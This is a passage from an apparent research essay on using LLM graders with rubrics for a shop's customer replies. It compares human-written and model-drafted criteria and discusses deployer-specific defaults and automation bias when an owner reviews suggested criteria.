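Specific criteria have mostly worked better in later grading experiments. In *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026), several Qwen models chose between a physician's answer to a health question and a worse one. The models did best with criteria that humans had written for that question. A set of 37 criteria shared across many questions worked less well, but better than no rubric. More general criteria produced more ties because both answers met them more often. The worse answers followed rubrics for unrelated questions, so they may have been easier to reject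 than the replies that optimization produces.

In RubricBench, graders without a rubric also had something close to a broad principle, an instruction to consider as many factors as possible. They scored between 39% and 57%, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 87% on general benchmarks. A broad instruction seems to work when the better response is fairly obvious and to fail when the worse one looks more impressive.

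### When a model might know better than the owner

There is still a good case for trusting a capable model's judgment of a good reply over the owner's written criteria. People leave out about half of what matters to them, and models meet many ordinary requirements without being told. The owner may also ask for something easy to describe, such as brevity, and the grader will enforce it even when it could identify a longer answer as more helpful. In Mahmoud's medical experiment, graders with the rubric preferred the trained model, but the same graders without it detected that its answers had become worse. Models also keep improving, while the next shop owner's criteria will probably be no better than this one's.

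Experts wrote the human rubrics in RubricBench, so its results don't refute this argument. A fair test would have shop owners write criteria, have a model draft others from the same description, and compare the grades from each set with the owners' careful judgments of new replies. None of the studies described here ran such a test.

The argument is much weaker for requirements that differ from one deployer to another. Two kitchenware shops could give a model the same description, even though one sends free replacements to keep its customers and the other can't afford to. The model then has no basis for giving them different criteria. If its default on some point suits 80% of shops, it will be wrong for the other 20%, and the model can't tell from the description which shops those are. With five such independent points, the defaults would suit only $0.8^5$, or about 33%, of shops on all five.

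*Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) describes a set of student answers for which the human rubrics assessed how many scientific questions a student asked and how varied they were. The generated rubrics instead rewarded depth of understanding and particular biological concepts. Both sets of rubrics covered reasonable things to teach, but only the human ones matched the purpose of the exercise. Lee and colleagues similarly argue that financial institutions need separate standards because their compliance rules, permitted data and definitions of risk differ.

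### Accepting suggestions without checking them

The owner could review a model's draft and correct the defaults that don't suit her shop, but she might approve them too easily. Suppose the model suggests "offers an alternative, such as a replacement or store credit, when a refund isn't possible", and she accepts it because it sounds like good service. If the shop offers neither replacements nor store credit, the grader will reward false promises directly, whereas her original criteria rewarded them only when the grader mistook them for solutions.

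The nearest evidence concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. It also cites an experiment in which a chatbot's writing suggestions shifted both the opinions people expressed in their texts and the opinions they held. If suggested criteria work the same way, the owner may come to believe she wanted them all along, and a later review wouldn't catch them.

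The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found this bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. The bias was weaker or absent in most studies where domain experts did realistic work. This is encouraging for the owner, who knows her shop and bears the consequences of its mistakes, but she may be less used to judging the wording of a criterion than judging a reply.

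These studies tested advice and writing help, not suggested criteria. Researchers could test suggested criteria more directly by adding some that contradict participants' own policies to a drafted list, then counting how many the participants leave in. Checking a drafted list could be a lot of work. Three of the five drafting methods that Zhang and colleagues examined produced 13 to 15 criteria per request on average, and about 70% to 75% of these matched nothing in the human rubric. The matching was strict, so many of the extra criteria may have been harmless. But if three of them conflicted with the shop's policies and the owner had an 80% chance of catching each, at least one would remain about half the time. Showing her a reply that each criterion would reward might help, because she would probably notice an offer of store credit more readily in a message to a customer than in a list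 of criteria.
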